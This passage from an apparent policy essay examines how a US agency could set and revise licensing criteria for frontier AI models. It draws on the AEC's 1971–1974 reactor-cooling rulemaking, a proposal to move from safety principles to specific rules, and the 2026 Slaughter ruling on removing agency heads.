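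An AI agency could use the same tool for a model that teaches its user no biology but persuades contract laboratories to do the work. It would publish a condition, such as a trial in which volunteers try to place orders with cooperating laboratories, and take comments for thirty days. The condition would do the developer little harm if the agency issued it while the model was still in training, as *Certified Safe* proposes for its lists of requirements. The agency could then turn recurring conditions into a general rule. The FAA spent years attaching cybersecurity conditions to individual aircraft designs, and in August 2024 it proposed adding such standards to its regulations.

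### Expiry dates

Cortez suggests that agencies write rules with expiry dates, but when rules are slow to make, an agency may have to start on a replacement before it has much experience with the original. If the ten-point limit expires three years after it takes effect, and a replacement takes 30 months, the agency must start on the replacement after six months, when it will have decided about five applications under the limit. If the limit lasted five years, the agency would have 30 months of experience before it had to start.

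The regulation should also specify what happens when the limit expires. If the limit simply disappears, a developer with a dangerous model has a reason to wait until then to apply. If all licensing stops until a new limit is ready, the agency's delay holds up every developer. It would be better to turn the limit into a presumption after three years. A ten-point gain would still ordinarily lead to a refusal, but the developer could argue in its own case that the number was out of date. The agency could no longer rely on *Storer*, which would give officials a reason to finish the replacement on time.

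### The reactor-cooling dispute

Opponents of nuclear power were asking in license hearings what happens if a reactor loses its cooling water. Between 1971 and 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) moved that question into a single rulemaking. In February 1971 the AEC adopted a regulation requiring a system to provide "abundant emergency core cooling", but "abundant" was about as vague as "adequate" would be as a criterion for an AI license.

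That June, after new tests, the AEC published four interim criteria without a hearing and applied them immediately. One limited the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, because hotter metal might become brittle and shatter. The AEC listed acceptable methods for calculating the temperature but let applicants propose others.

The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) describes what followed at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, raised 31 safety objections to the plant's operating license. The licensing board sent one to a hearing, and 20 others did not go forward. The board treated the remaining ten as challenges to the AEC's regulations and cooling criteria rather than to the plant. In November 1971, before the hearing began, the AEC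 announced a rulemaking on cooling for all reactors, and the board then declined to consider the ten objections.

The rulemaking hearings lasted 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. Government scientists disagreed with one another, and *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) quotes Dan Ford, who represented the Union of Concerned Scientists, as astonished by how many of them held views far from the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) official position. A hearing about one plant would probably not have brought all these scientists together. The staff submitted its final recommendations in April 1973 in the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1973) sent its comments that September.

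The new criteria took effect on January 28, 1974, 31 months after the interim ones. They lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and gave existing plants six months to show that they complied. Pilgrim had received its license in September 1972 and had been free to run at full power under the disputed interim criteria.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that license. It reasoned that if the AEC could not combine the challenges and keep issuing licenses in the meantime, opponents could impose a moratorium by repeating the same challenges in every case. It also thought the group had received a fair hearing in the rulemaking. But the judges said they would have had to think hard about the result if the AEC had held substantial evidence against its interim criteria.

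An AI agency could copy much of this. It could issue interim limits within months, use them for the first 25 applications, and send every general objection to one proceeding where outside scientists could testify. It could also set the result a model must achieve and let developers propose their own trials, as the AEC did with its calculations.

But it should not copy the interim criteria's legal form. The AEC called them a policy statement, and under *Pacific Gas* an agency must defend a policy statement again in each later case. An interim final rule, issued with a showing of good cause, would be a sounder basis for refusing to hear objections to the criteria in individual licensing cases.

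The AEC could also correct its mistakes more easily than an AI agency can. If Pilgrim had failed to meet the new criteria, the AEC could have made it run at lower power. An AI agency can restrict a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. It should therefore set stricter interim limits for models with published weights, or postpone those licenses until the rule is final.

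The 31 months it took to set the 1974 temperature limit were short compared with the decades it remained in use. The limit lasted because the behavior of hot metal does not change, but few numbers in an AI license will last as long.

### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar sequence for AI. The government would first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", although it could set some specific rules from the start. Regulators and outside assessors would closely monitor how each company complied, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. Over time, the requirements would probably become more specific.

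Their distinction is about how specific a requirement is, while the APA's is about how the agency makes it. An agency can put only a principle in a regulation, or a very specific test in a license order. Their proposal therefore works with any of the routes, but in practice it would leave most early criteria to individual decisions and guidance.

Schuett and colleagues base their recommendation on seven stated assumptions, and they accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of them are wrong. Several are easy to accept for the sample criterion. The risks change quickly, many safety practices are new, and a developer knows more than anyone else about its own safeguards. One specific rule they give as an example would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers.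 That rule would tie companies to one technique while researchers were still looking for better ones.

Schuett and colleagues make two other assumptions that are in tension. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but also that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. The second may well be true, since it is easier to find a flaw in a safeguard than to specify a good one. But judging ten companies' practices under a vague principle also takes skilled people, and an agency without them will tend to accept whatever the companies say. A weak agency could at least check compliance with a crude limit of ten points.

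They also assume that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Five large companies with legal departments and regular contact with officials probably can, but a new company that must persuade investors to pay for its first training run will find it harder.

The proposal's main weakness under US law is that nothing would force the agency to move from principles to rules. Medical software companies waited eighteen years for the FDA to finish a policy that it eventually withdrew. In the reactor dispute, repeated objections led the AEC to start a rulemaking within five months, but AI developers that are getting their licenses will have little reason to object. Congress could require the agency to propose a rule on any question that had decided, say, five applications. A rule may take 30 months, so the agency would have to start in its first year to have one in its third.

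### How easily a new administration could reverse each route

Before 2026, Congress could have tried to protect a gradual plan like this by giving it to a commission whose members served fixed terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains why that would no longer work. On June 29, the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such restrictions.

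Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices lack executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In a separate, narrow ruling the same day, the Court found that the administration had not let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when the president fired her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). An agency that licenses AI models looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank.

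*Slaughter* would make little difference to the July FRONTIER Act, which gives its powers to the Commerce Department, whose leaders the president could already remove. But it rules out the most familiar way to keep license criteria stable, an independent commission, because a new president can now replace the leaders of any AI commission on the first day. Stability therefore has to come from the form of the criteria.

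Guidance is the easiest route to reverse. A new agency head can withdraw a list of accepted tests within a day, without taking public comment, and the next developer will apply under whatever replaces it.

Precedents from license decisions last somewhat longer. New officials need an application before they can announce a different reading of "material help", and they must justify the change under *Fox*. With ten applications a year, they might wait only a few weeks for a suitable case. Licenses already granted are safer than these precedents because the APA limits their withdrawal.

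A regulation is the hardest for officials to reverse directly. They must propose the change, take comments, and give reasons that will survive review under *State Farm*. A determined administration can still do this faster than its predecessors made the rule. New officials could also weaken the rule without repealing it, by granting waivers freely, reinterpreting an unclear phrase, declining to pursue companies that released models without a license, or letting an expiry date pass. The provisions that keep a rule up to date, such as waivers and expiry dates, also make it easy to abandon. Congress could limit this by requiring published reasons for every waiver and by keeping an expired limit in force as a presumption until the agency replaced it.

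Courts would review stricter criteria more often than lenient ones. A developer refused a license under a stricter criterion has an obvious injury and will sue. Reversals toward leniency will often go unreviewed, whichever route the agency used, for the same reason that lenient guidance does.

Careful findings give some protection in all three forms, because under *Fox* an agency must give a fuller justification when it contradicts its own earlier findings. If the agency has published trials showing that help with failed experiments gets beginners much closer to a working product, officials who want to disregard that kind of help will have to explain what is wrong with the trials.
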